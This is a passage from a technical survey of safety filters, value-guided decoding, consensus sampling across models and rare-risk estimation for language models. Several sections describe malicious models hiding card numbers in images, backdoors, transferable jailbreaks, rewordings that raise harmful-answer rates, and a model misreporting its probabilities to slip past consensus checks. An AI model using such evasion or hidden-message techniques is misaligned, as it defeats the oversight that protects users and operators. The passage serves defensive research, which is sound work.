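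With 76% of completions unsafe, discarding half the pool cannot bring the rate below 52%, even if everything discarded is unsafe. At that level, discarding by the predictor's estimates worked as well as discarding the continuations that had turned out worst, but this is limited evidence of the predictor's accuracy. When 90% of the pool was discarded, the predictor left 22% unsafe, while discarding by the actual results brought the rate close to zero. The predictor was good at finding the worst continuations but less good at picking out the safest, which is harder and more important when safe candidates are rare. Another AI model judged the completions, so these rates also depend on that model's accuracy.

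### A bound on needless interventions

A system that intervenes whenever a response looks risky will also alter many responses that would have ended safely. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that limits how often this happens. At each step, the rule allows only tokens after which the chance of ending safely is at least a threshold c, without changing their relative probabilities.

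In the example with two openings, a threshold of 0.4 allows both and keeps them at 50% each. A threshold of 0.6 blocks the second opening, even though half of its continuations are safe and those make up 36% of all safe responses.

For a single prompt, and with exact values of h, the share of safe responses that the rule interrupts is at most

(c / (1 − c)) × (p / (1 − p))

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − h) / h, as the response grows. Among responses that end safely, the expected value of these odds stays at the starting odds, p / (1 − p). The probability that a non-negative quantity of this kind ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. The rule intervenes when the odds exceed (1 − c) / c, so using this threshold as the level gives the bound.

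If 10% of responses are unsafe and c is 0.2, the rule interrupts at most 2.8% of the safe ones. If 99% are unsafe, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The chance of ending safely on such a prompt starts below the threshold, so the rule intervenes immediately.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that the rule never makes a prompt less safe and keeps the chance of a safe ending at or above c. With exact values of h, it would remove the risk completely, because h is either 0 or 1 after the last token and the rule allows only 1. It also would not run out of allowed tokens before then, because the current chance of a safe ending is the average of the chances after each possible next token. If the current chance is at least c, at least one next token must pass.

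The difficulty arises at the first token, where the tokens that pass can have a total probability of at most (1 − p) / c. With p at 99% and c at 0.5, that is 2%, so a system that draws a handful of candidates will probably find none that pass. Einbinder and colleagues' software then continues with the candidate that has the highest estimated value, so it still answers. *DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method that scores candidate tokens by how little the text would resemble descriptions of harmful topics, and returns a fixed refusal if none scores high enough.

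Since real systems only have estimates of h, Einbinder and colleagues also set the threshold from data. They collect responses known to be safe, record the lowest estimate that each one reaches, and choose c so that only a small enough share of these lowest estimates fall below c. This limits needless interventions however bad the estimates are, provided that the collected responses are typical of the safe ones the system will produce. It does not limit how many unsafe responses get through. For example, an estimator that gave every text the same value could meet the limit by never intervening, which would let every unsafe response through.

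On three collections of prompts, the rule raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, from 86% to 92.5% and from 76% to 93.5%. These results used permissive settings that allowed the system to alter up to 45%, 65% and 85% of safe responses respectively. An altered response can still be helpful, but tighter limits would bring smaller gains in safety. The same AI model labelled the training data and judged the results, which may make the method look better than it is. Most of the original responses were already safe, so the test does not show how the rule would perform under attack.

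### How errors in the estimates carry through

Reweighting with wrong safety estimates can make unsafe outputs more likely. Suppose a system reweights only the opening word in the earlier example. With correct estimates, the probability of an unsafe output falls from 30% to 24%. If the estimates are swapped, so that the riskier opening appears 90% safe, the probability rises from 30% to 36%.

Small errors in the estimates can also build up. If each estimate is within 1% of the true value, a single step can change a response's relative probability by about 2%, but over 100 steps the change can reach a factor of seven. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the estimates are slightly too high after one particular letter, and the output's distance from the correct distribution grows with the square root of the response's length. All the responses in their example still meet the requirement,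 because the estimates are correctly zero for any text that has broken it. A safety predictor that missed some violations would also let unsafe responses through.

Reweighting can also fail when estimates come too late. In a second example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the estimate reflects each choice only one step later, so it gives every candidate the same value and the system behaves exactly like the unmodified model.

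The late information is still useful if the system can undo earlier steps. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, sometimes erases the last step it added. The chance of adding a particular step is proportional to its base probability times its estimated value, and the chance of erasing is proportional to the estimated value of the current text. If a step looked promising but its continuations do not, erasing becomes more likely than continuing. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB approaches the correct distribution, without errors building up, when the estimates are always within a constant factor of the true values and the score of a finished response is exact. The number of moves grows roughly with the cube of the response's length, or with the square in an improved version. For safety, an exact final score would require a perfect safety test for finished responses. Their experiments used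 tasks whose results are easy to check, such as balancing brackets and writing test cases for code.

Einbinder and colleagues' threshold limits the effect of errors differently, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. They compared it with a common alternative that weights tokens by an exponential function of the estimate. When they added random noise twice as large as the normal variation in the estimates at every step, the threshold rule still produced harmless responses 87.5% to 94.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% to 89% for the exponential rule. Independent noise may partly average out over a long response, but an error that always favoured the same kind of harmful continuation would not. If many tokens lay close to the threshold, even a small error of this kind could change which ones the system allowed.

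## Unsafe responses that no test can recognise, and agreement between models

A safety score can help only if it tends to differ between safe and unsafe responses, and for some harms it may not. A long program can contain a deliberate security flaw that looks like ordinary code, and a picture of a horse can carry a hidden message. If no available test can distinguish such outputs from harmless ones, no weights based on those tests will make the unsafe outputs rarer. Kalai and colleagues therefore use the probabilities that several models assign to a response, which the response itself does not contain.

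### When a score carries no information

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the scores of unsafe responses follow the same distribution as the scores of safe ones. Safe and unsafe responses then have the same mean weight, however the system turns scores into weights, so by the odds identity the risk stays at p. Best-of-N does not reduce the risk either, because a response's score is independent of its safety. The highest-scoring of 1,000 draws is unsafe with probability p, the same as the first draw.

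A filter can still lower the unsafe probability by refusing to answer, but it blocks safe responses at the same rate. In the bank of ten responses, a filter that blocks half of all responses at random leaves a 15% chance of a dangerous recipe, a 35% chance of a safe response and a 50% chance of no answer.

Cryptographers usually work with a slightly weaker condition, called computational indistinguishability. Two sources of text meet it if no efficient program accepts the outputs of one noticeably more often than those of the other. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Suppose the safe and unsafe responses to a prompt meet this condition, and let δ be the largest gap in acceptance rates that any efficient program achieves. If an efficient scorer gives weights between 0 and 1, a program could accept each response with a probability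 equal to its weight, so the mean weights of safe and unsafe responses differ by at most δ. Reweighting can then change the odds of an unsafe response by at most a fraction δ / (mean safe weight). If δ is one in a million and the mean safe weight is ½, the odds change by at most 0.0002%.

### A cryptographic limit on output filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that harms of this kind exist. It shows that for any language model, there is a second model that runs about as fast and whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. The filter sees both the prompt and the response, and it may use more computing power than the model.

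The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a long, preset amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel. Nobody has proved that these puzzles exist, though cryptographers have proposed several candidates. Quantum computers could break the older candidates, but newer ones rely on a problem called Learning With Errors, which may resist quantum attacks.

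The theorem's measure of harm is a function that assigns a level of harm to every output. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this function during use, although both may have learned from labelled examples. Ball and colleagues interpret the level as the harm an output turns out to do in the world, which is known only when someone acts on the output. They give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

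If a candidate set mixed responses from the two models, no efficient score could make the harmful model's responses noticeably rarer without discarding nearly everything. But the theorem shows only that such a model and such a harm exist. It does not show whether any current model behaves this way or how common such harms are.

It also does not apply to ordinary harmful text. Ball and colleagues point out that filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A recipe for toxic gas is dangerous because a reader can follow it, so a good enough filter can detect it. Real filters miss some of these recipes because the filters are inaccurate, and better training can improve their accuracy.

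Ball and colleagues conclude broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They apply this conclusion to a proposal by Bengio and others, in which one AI system assesses experiments that another suggests. They argue that even a stronger assessor might miss some dangerous experiments. The theorem supports that claim but gives no reason to expect that filters usually fail. It also applies only to filters that see nothing beyond the prompt and the response. A system that examines the model's internal workings, or compares the model's probabilities with those of other models, has more information.

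### An idea from copyright protection

Comparing two models' probabilities began as a way to stop generative models from copying. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data into two parts so that each copyrighted work appears in only one, and train a model on each part. They then give every response a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it. One model may have memorised a song, but the other was not trained on it and would reproduce it only by chance, so the smaller probability is tiny.

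This works better the more the models agree. The overlap of several models is the sum, over all responses, of the smallest probability that any of them assigns to the response. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no possible response in common. Vyas and colleagues prove that the combined model is at most 1 / overlap times as likely to copy a work as the model that was not trained on it. In their example, each of two models outputs its own memorised text half the time and otherwise draws from a shared distribution. The overlap is ½, and the combined model never outputs either text.

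They tried a related rule on image models. They added many copies of two pictures to a training set and trained a model on the full set. They then rejected any image from this model if the model gave it far more probability than a model trained on half of the data did. None of 2,000 images that passed the rule copied either picture, and the rule rejected only 3.5% of the full model's images.

In copyright protection, the danger is accidental memorisation by models that are not malicious. Kalai and colleagues adapted the idea to a collection of models in which some may be malicious and nobody knows which. They reason that if two models independently produced the same response, malice in one of them could not explain the match. Two models almost never produce the same long response, but giving a response similar probabilities is evidence of the same kind. For example, a model that hides a message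 in an innocent-looking picture gives that picture a far higher probability than ordinary models do.

This rules out a brilliant answer that only one model would give. Kalai and colleagues accept that limitation because the one model that gives it might be malicious. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency approved and that seemed the most elegant design of its time. Years later, it emerged that the National Security Agency had built a secret weakness into it.

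### How consensus sampling works

The operator has k models and chooses two numbers. One is s, the number of models it is willing to assume are safe, and the other is R, the largest number of rounds. Each round has these steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to that response, and sort these from smallest to largest.
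3. Return the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k. Otherwise, start the next round.

If no round returns a response, the system abstains.

The base distribution here is the plain mixture, which picks a model at random and returns its response. The weight is the ratio in step 3, which never exceeds 1. This rule always accepts a response that is equally probable under all the models, and almost always rejects one that only a single model is likely to produce. A malicious model therefore can't make an output look common just by producing it often, as it could if responses were weighted by how common they are within one model.

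Suppose there are three models, the operator sets s = 2, and a prompt has only three possible responses. Responses a and b are safe and x is unsafe. Models 1 and 2 are ordinary, while model 3 always returns x.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (safe) | 59% | 40% | 0% | 33% | 20% | 61% |
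| b (safe) | 40% | 59% | 0% | 33% | 20% | 61% |
| x (unsafe) | 1% | 1% | 100% | 34% | 1% | 3% |

The plain mixture returns x 34% of the time. A single round of consensus sampling returns a and b 20% of the time each and x 1% of the time. The remaining 59% of the time, it returns nothing and the next round begins.

| Rounds allowed (R) | Unsafe response | Safe response | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
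| 1 | 1.0% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 97.1% | 0.5% |
| No limit | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0% |

As with a filter, more rounds reduce abstentions but don't change the unsafe share of the answers, which here is 2.4%. This is higher than the 1% risk of model 1 or model 2 alone, because we don't know which model to avoid.

### Why the risk is limited

In any one round, the chance of drawing a particular response is the average of its k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of accepting the response gives the average of its s smallest probabilities. Over at most R rounds, the chance of returning the response is therefore at most R times that average.

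Now add up these limits over the unsafe set. The s smallest probabilities of a response never add up to more than the probabilities from any other choice of s models. Replacing them, for every unsafe response, with the probabilities from one fixed group of s models can therefore only raise the total. Choosing the s models with the lowest unsafe probability as this group gives

unsafe probability ≤ R × average unsafe probability of the s safest models

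In the example, the limit at R = 3 is 3 × 1% = 3%, compared with an actual risk of 1.9%. The system doesn't need to identify the safest models, because that group appears only in the proof. The same argument works for every possible unsafe set.

Kalai and colleagues also express the limit in terms of information. Consensus sampling behaves exactly as if the s safe models had written R responses and the other models could influence only which of these the system returns, or whether it abstains. With R + 1 possible outcomes, the other models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits per prompt. For R = 3 the limit is two bits, whereas encoding a 20-digit card number takes 67 bits.

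The limit is a multiple of the safe models' risk, so it is useful only for harms that safe models almost never cause. Kalai and colleagues show this with random 64-bit strings, some of which contain a secret. If the secret is one bit long, about half of all innocent strings contain it by chance, and consensus sampling has almost nothing to suppress. A 16-bit secret appears by chance in only about one in 65,000 strings, so a model that often includes it differs clearly from the safe models.

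### When the system gives no answer

Let Z be the chance that a single round returns something, which is the sum over all responses of the average of the s smallest probabilities. As with a filter that has a retry limit,

probability of abstention = (1 − Z)^R

In the example, Z is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.41, and three rounds all fail with probability 0.59³, or 20.5%.

If most of the models are safe, their overlap sets a minimum for Z. With three models and s = 2, the second-smallest probability of a response is at least the smaller of the two that the safe models assign, whatever probability the third assigns. Z is therefore at least half the overlap of the safe models. In the example, the overlap is 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.81, so Z is at least 0.405 and the chance of abstention after three rounds is at most 21.1%. If the overlap were only 0.2, the limit after R rounds would be 0.9^R, which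 takes 22 rounds to fall below 10%. The general limit is (1 − Δ/s)^R, where Δ is the largest overlap among any k − s + 1 of the safe models.

The limit on risk holds even without a safe majority, unlike the limit on abstention. Suppose the operator in the example cautiously sets s = 1, so that only the smallest probability counts. Model 3 gives a and b a probability of zero, so only x can pass, with a 1% chance per round. After three rounds, the system has returned x 3.0% of the time and abstained the other 97%. Kalai and colleagues describe a smaller s as safer, but here it raises the risk from 1.9% to 3.0% and makes every answer unsafe. The guarantee still holds, because 3.0% is within three times the safest model's 1% risk, but it gives weak protection, since the risk would reach 63% after 100 rounds.

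Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can match both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk of consensus sampling. The worst case covers every possible unsafe set, so a different rule can still do better against a particular one. For example, a system could weight each response by the median of the three models' probabilities and never abstain. It would return x 1.2% of the time, half as often as consensus sampling with unlimited rounds. But if the unsafe response were a instead of x, the two safest models would be models 2 and 3, with an average risk of 20%. The median rule's risk would be 2.47 times that average, and consensus sampling's would be 2.44 times.

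With unlimited rounds, consensus sampling has a factor of 1/Z, or 2.44, for every response. Any other rule that always answers must give at least one response more probability than consensus sampling does, and that response might be the unsafe one.

### Pictures with hidden card numbers

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on pictures that the image model Janus-Pro-7B generated from 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources were ordinary runs of the model. The third used a published technique to hide a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture. The third source's 150 pictures looked ordinary, but a matching decoder recovered the number from all of them. The table gives the results for s = 2, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

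| Method | Picture with a hidden number | No picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 33% (17–53%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0% (0–12%) | 37% (20–56%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0% (0–12%) | 23% (10–42%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0% (0–12%) | 10% (2–27%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

The mixture's rate of 33% follows from the design, since one of the three sources always hid a number. The observed rate for consensus sampling was zero, but with only 30 prompts this is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the experiment.

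The adversary was also deliberately simple. For each prompt, it gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture a probability of 0. The ordinary sources gave that picture almost no probability, so the rule was practically certain to reject it. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly and Z in the abstention formula was ½. The expected abstention rates for R = 1 to 4 are therefore 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%. The absence of abstentions at R = 4 was partly luck, since a true rate of 6% produces none in 30 prompts about 14% of the time.

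Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It confirms that the procedure works on real image probabilities, but it uses one model as both safe sources, so it doesn't test the hardest part of the problem, getting separately trained models to overlap.

### Little overlap in long texts

Two good models can answer a question equally well in completely different words. To measure how quickly this reduces overlap, Vyas and colleagues trained two language models with 350 million parameters in the same way on separate parts of a text collection. For a single token, the overlap was typically about 85%, but small differences multiply over a long text. If every token matched the averages they measured, the overlap for a text of 100 tokens would be at most about 13% and could be as low as one in seven million. For 1,000 tokens, it would be at most about one in 500 million. The lower limit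 for 100 tokens comes from multiplying the token overlaps, and both upper limits come from a second measure of distance in the same experiment. Models from different companies would probably overlap even less.

To answer often, the system needs roughly 1/Z rounds. If Z is one in a million, it needs about a million rounds, and the limit on risk becomes a million times the safe models' risk. That is acceptable for some harms. A safe model would produce a given 20-digit number by chance about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so the limit would still be one in 10¹⁴. But if safe models gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, the limit would exceed 100% and therefore provide no guarantee.

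Kalai and colleagues suggest multiplying every acceptance probability by a constant, with the result capped at 1. The system then abstains much less without more rounds, but the limit on risk rises by the same constant. They argue that an adversary who cannot see the other models may be unable to exploit the higher limit. That is plausible, but it replaces part of the proof with an assumption about what the adversary knows.

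Overlap is much higher when few answers are possible. If one model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, their overlap is 90%. Chemical formulas and short factual answers may also overlap well. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues propose generating answers in a way that makes them overlap. For example, several large models could each give a short hint to the same small model, which would write the answer. The small model's text is less likely to contain sophisticated hidden content, and its answers would overlap if the hints were similar. They have not tested this.

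### Agreement one token at a time

A system can avoid abstention by combining the models at every token, where their overlap is high. Vyas and colleagues did this in their language experiment, and the combined model predicted text slightly better than either original. However, this method weakens the guarantee, because each token can multiply the probability of copying by about 1/0.85, relative to the model that never saw the work. Over 100 tokens, the factor can grow to seven million.

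Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, found that in practice a rule that always gives two models equal influence can drift towards text that one of them has memorised, because it ignores how the text began. Their method, CP-Fuse, tracks how probable the text so far is under each model and gives less influence to the model that has dominated. They trained pairs of models until each had memorised 3,000 samples, and CP-Fuse then reduced copying by a factor of more than 25 without making the stories or code worse. Their theory explains why the method discourages copying but does not quantify the remaining risk.

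Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, identifies gaps in the original copyright guarantee. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so a user can extract a protected text in small pieces with a series of prompts. Cohen also proves that for some training methods, the combined model can recite a work in full when the prompt contains only the work's unprotected ideas. This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their limit divides by the overlap and so permits almost anything when the overlap is tiny. A system that must always answer has to assign its probability to some response, even if the only response on which the models agree is a bad one. The example with s = 1 has the same flaw.

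Developers can also use agreement between models in training. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who buys training data for one task from several suppliers, some of which may have poisoned it. The researchers train a separate model on each supplier's data, combine the models' probabilities token by token to write new training responses, and train a fresh model on these responses. Suppose one supplier's data raises the probability of a harmful word from 1% to 3% and another's leaves it at 1%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 2%, which keeps half of the increase. Taking the minimum gives 1%, before rescaling so that the probabilities of all words sum to 100%.

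In one experiment, all the data taught models to end replies with a joke, and each supplier's data also used lists of numbers to teach a hidden preference for a particular animal. The final model kept the jokes, but the hidden preferences became weaker. Running the final model takes only as much compute as running a single model. The method assumes that more suppliers teach the desired behaviour than teach any one fault, which a developer cannot check directly.

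### Faults that the models share

All these methods filter out responses that only a minority of the models would give. If the supposedly safe models share a fault, the unsafe response passes. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that raises the probability of x to 20% in both ordinary models. One returns a with probability 50% and b with probability 30%, and the other has these two probabilities swapped. Model 3 still always returns x. With R = 3, consensus sampling returns x 35% of the time and abstains 12.5% of the time. That 35% risk is lower than the plain mixture's 47%, but higher than the 20% from using either ordinary model alone.

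Kalai and colleagues therefore expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. But some jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) work on many models, regardless of who trained them.

Models with similar data and training overlap more, but they are also more likely to have learned the same bad behaviour. Using models from several companies does not guarantee that their faults differ, as Kohli found with nine judges. The theorem does not resolve this trade-off, because it takes the number of safe models as given.

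### Access to the models' probabilities

Consensus sampling requires the probability that every model assigns to every candidate response. Many commercial services return only text, so most of their customers cannot use the method.

The reported probabilities also have to be the ones the models sample from. Suppose model 3 always returns x but reports a probability of 1% for it. All three reported probabilities are then 1%, so the rule accepts x every time it is drawn, and the risk in the first round alone is 34% instead of 1%. The operator can prevent this by drawing each token itself from the probabilities the model supplies. If the model is behind someone else's interface, the operator would have to trust the provider.

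### A version that always answers

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical. They propose Reliable Consensus Sampling, first released in December 2025, which runs the same R rounds but stores the rejected responses. If every round fails, it takes the s rejected responses that had the highest chances of acceptance, or all of them if there are fewer than s. For each response, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assigned to it, then returns the response with the highest total.

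Cui and colleagues prove that the unsafe probability is at most

R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the fallback returns an unsafe response. They treat the second term as negligible, because Z is above zero and (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is exactly the abstention rate of the original method. If it is negligible, the original method hardly ever abstains and the fallback is almost unnecessary. If abstention is common enough to be a problem, the second term is large. With Z at one in a million and R = 100, the system would use the fallback 99.99% of the time, and the proof would say almost nothing about its safety.

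The new method therefore keeps the original level of protection only if the models overlap enough for abstention to be rare or the fallback usually picks a safe response. The example with three models shows how the second condition can fail. The last step favours the response with the highest probability from any single model, and model 3 gives x a probability of 100%. The fallback returns x if at least two of the three rejected responses are x, which happens 59% of the times it runs. The total risk rises from 1.9% to 14%. Cui and colleagues also describe a compromise that tosses a coin to choose between abstaining and using the fallback. In the example, it would have a risk of 8% and would abstain 10% of the time.

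In their experiments, the new method had an average "safe rate" of 77.4%, compared with 12.6% for consensus sampling. But this rate is the share of requests that a safe model ended up answering, so every abstention counts against consensus sampling. The table separates abstentions from answers by unsafe models.

| Condition | Original: safe model answers | Original: no answer | Original: unsafe model answers | New method: safe model answers | New method: unsafe model answers |
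|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The new method returned an unsafe model's answer about twice as often on average, 22.6% of the time compared with 11.7%. But when it did return an answer, the answer was more likely to come from a safe model, 77% of the time compared with 52%. Which method is better depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than no answer. If the danger is a hidden flaw in software that many people will use, abstaining is probably better.

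These figures are also weak evidence about real models. Cui and colleagues simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of ordinary ones. They recorded which model produced each answer but did not check whether the answer was harmful. They acknowledge that output probabilities are often unavailable and suggest asking each model to score the candidates instead. The proof does not cover such scores, and a malicious model could be designed to report any score.

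They also propose that when someone discovers that a past answer was unsafe, the system should find the model that gave that answer the highest probability and exclude it from similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. However, if no test can recognise a harm, people may discover it only after the damage has occurred.

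## How small risks add up over many draws

Most of the limits above apply to a single returned response. A system that returns an unsafe response once in 10,000 attempts looks safe to anyone who tries it a few times, but a popular service returns billions of responses. The chance of at least one failure grows with every draw, and the failure rates that matter at that scale are too low to measure by ordinary testing.

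### The chance of at least one unsafe response

Let q be the unsafe probability of the response that the system finally returns, after any reweighting, filtering or ranking. If m responses are independent, all of them are safe with probability (1 − q)^m, so

chance of at least one unsafe response = 1 − (1 − q)^m

When the probability q of an unsafe response on each draw is small, the probability of at least one unsafe response in m draws is close to 1 − e^(−qm), so only the product qm matters. Let W be the average number of draws until the first unsafe response. The user makes one draw, and with probability 1 − q it is safe and the wait starts again. Therefore W = 1 + (1 − q)W, which gives W = 1/q.

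Many users would get an unsafe response in far fewer draws than the average. If q is 1 in 10,000, the average is 10,000 draws, but half of the users who kept drawing would get an unsafe response within about 6,900, and a tenth within about 1,050.

| Unsafe probability of one response | At least one in 1,000 responses | At least one in 1 million | Expected number in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% | 100,000 |
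| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1 |

Lowering q, the probability that a response is unsafe, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million prevents 99% of unsafe responses but still leaves about 1,000 unsafe responses in every billion. To keep the chance of even one unsafe response in a billion below 1%, q would have to be below about 1 in 100 billion.

### One response, one user and one deployment

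A person who sends a prompt once faces a risk of q. A persistent user who sends the same prompt m times, and needs only one harmful answer, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. A deployment answers many different prompts, each with its own unsafe probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define its aggregate risk as

1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_m)

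An average rate can accurately describe the risk across a deployment but misstate the risk from a user who keeps retrying one prompt. Suppose two services both have an average unsafe probability of 1 in 10,000. In the first, every prompt has exactly that risk. In the second, one prompt in 10,000 always produces an unsafe response and the rest never do, so a user who knows such a prompt needs only one attempt. For 1,000 prompts picked at random, both services have a 9.5% chance of at least one unsafe response. For one random prompt sent 1,000 times, the chance is 9.5% in the first service but only 0.01% in the second.

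Real models are often closer to the first service, as expected from Larsen's finding that a new random seed can turn a refusal into compliance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 openly harmful requests, without tricks to defeat the training. They compared one response at temperature 0 with 10,000 responses at temperature 1.

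| Model | Requests with a harmful response at temperature zero | Requests with at least one in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which responses were harmful, and its mistakes also add up over many draws. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 10,000 safe responses, so some of the requests in the last column may have produced nothing harmful.

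Persistent users can also rephrase their requests. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in a million attempts. One rewording raised this rate to 19%, which reduces the average number of attempts needed to get a harmful answer from about a million to about five.

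If each response has at most a probability q of being unsafe, whatever the prompt and whatever came before, the chance of at least one unsafe response among m is at most m × q, even if the draws are not independent. A guarantee of 1 in a million therefore limits the risk from a user with 1,000 attempts to 0.1%. Over a billion responses, the same guarantee limits the expected number of unsafe responses to 1,000, but it puts no useful limit on the chance that at least one occurs. The limit for consensus sampling applies to each prompt and adds up in the same way. A guarantee that holds only on average over prompts does not cover a user who searches for the worst prompt.

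### Harms that take several successes

Some harms, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent, require every step in a series to succeed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk of such harms depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose a task has k steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with a small probability p, and the agent has B attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the probability that it completes the task is about B × p^k. If it keeps its progress, the probability is about (Bp)^k / k!, as long as Bp is small.

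With four steps, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 per attempt and 100 attempts in total, the chance of completing all four steps is about 1 in 10 billion if each failure erases all progress and 1 in 275,000 if failures erase none. A rule applied to each step separately would use the same success rate in both cases.

These formulas also assume that one success does not make the next more likely. Suppose instead that some hidden condition, present in 1% of campaigns, makes every attempt succeed, and that attempts fail without it. An agent would then complete a two-step task in two attempts 1% of the time, although multiplying the two success rates gives 0.01%. For a harm that needs only one success, this dependence instead lowers the chance that a given campaign causes it, because the successes are concentrated in a few campaigns.

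### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a developer draws n responses and finds none unsafe. If each response has a probability q of being unsafe, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if n test responses contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand clean responses are therefore compatible with a risk of 0.3%, and showing that the risk is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. To show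 that a deployment has at most a 1% chance of any failure, a developer would need about 300 times as many clean test responses as the deployment will produce.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides about a model's harm rate. If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the odds that its harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of 14. The same result multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence.

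The limit also applies only to failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses a fraction f of unsafe responses, the upper limit rises to 3 / (n(1 − f)). For harms that no test can recognise, f is 1, and a clean result is no evidence that they are rare.

Large companies face the same limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations with a new model and counting the failures. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of unwanted behaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release. But the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the formula above, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10 million has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million samples.

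### Reweighting as a way to measure

A developer can measure a rare risk with far fewer draws by sampling from a different distribution in which unsafe responses are common, then correcting for the difference. This is importance sampling. Let r(y) be the probability of response y under the altered model and p(y) its probability under the original. Each unsafe draw counts as p(y) / r(y), each safe draw counts as zero, and the estimate is the average over all draws. It is right on average because the chance of drawing y cancels the denominator:

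Σ r(y) × p(y) / r(y) = Σ p(y), summing over the unsafe responses

The altered model must be able to produce every unsafe response the original can. Suppose a prompt has one safe response and two unsafe ones, A and B, with a combined probability of 0.01%.

| Response | Original model | Altered model | Value of each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99.99% | 50% | 0 |
| Unsafe A | 0.009% | 40% | 0.000225 |
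| Unsafe B | 0.001% | 10% | 0.0001 |

In a typical set of 100 draws from the altered model, 40 are A and 10 are B. The A values sum to 0.009 and the B values to 0.001, and dividing the total of 0.01 by 100 gives 0.01%, the correct risk. The standard error is about 11% of the true value. Plain sampling from the original model would need about 890,000 draws for the same precision, and 100 draws from that model would include no unsafe outputs 99% of the time.

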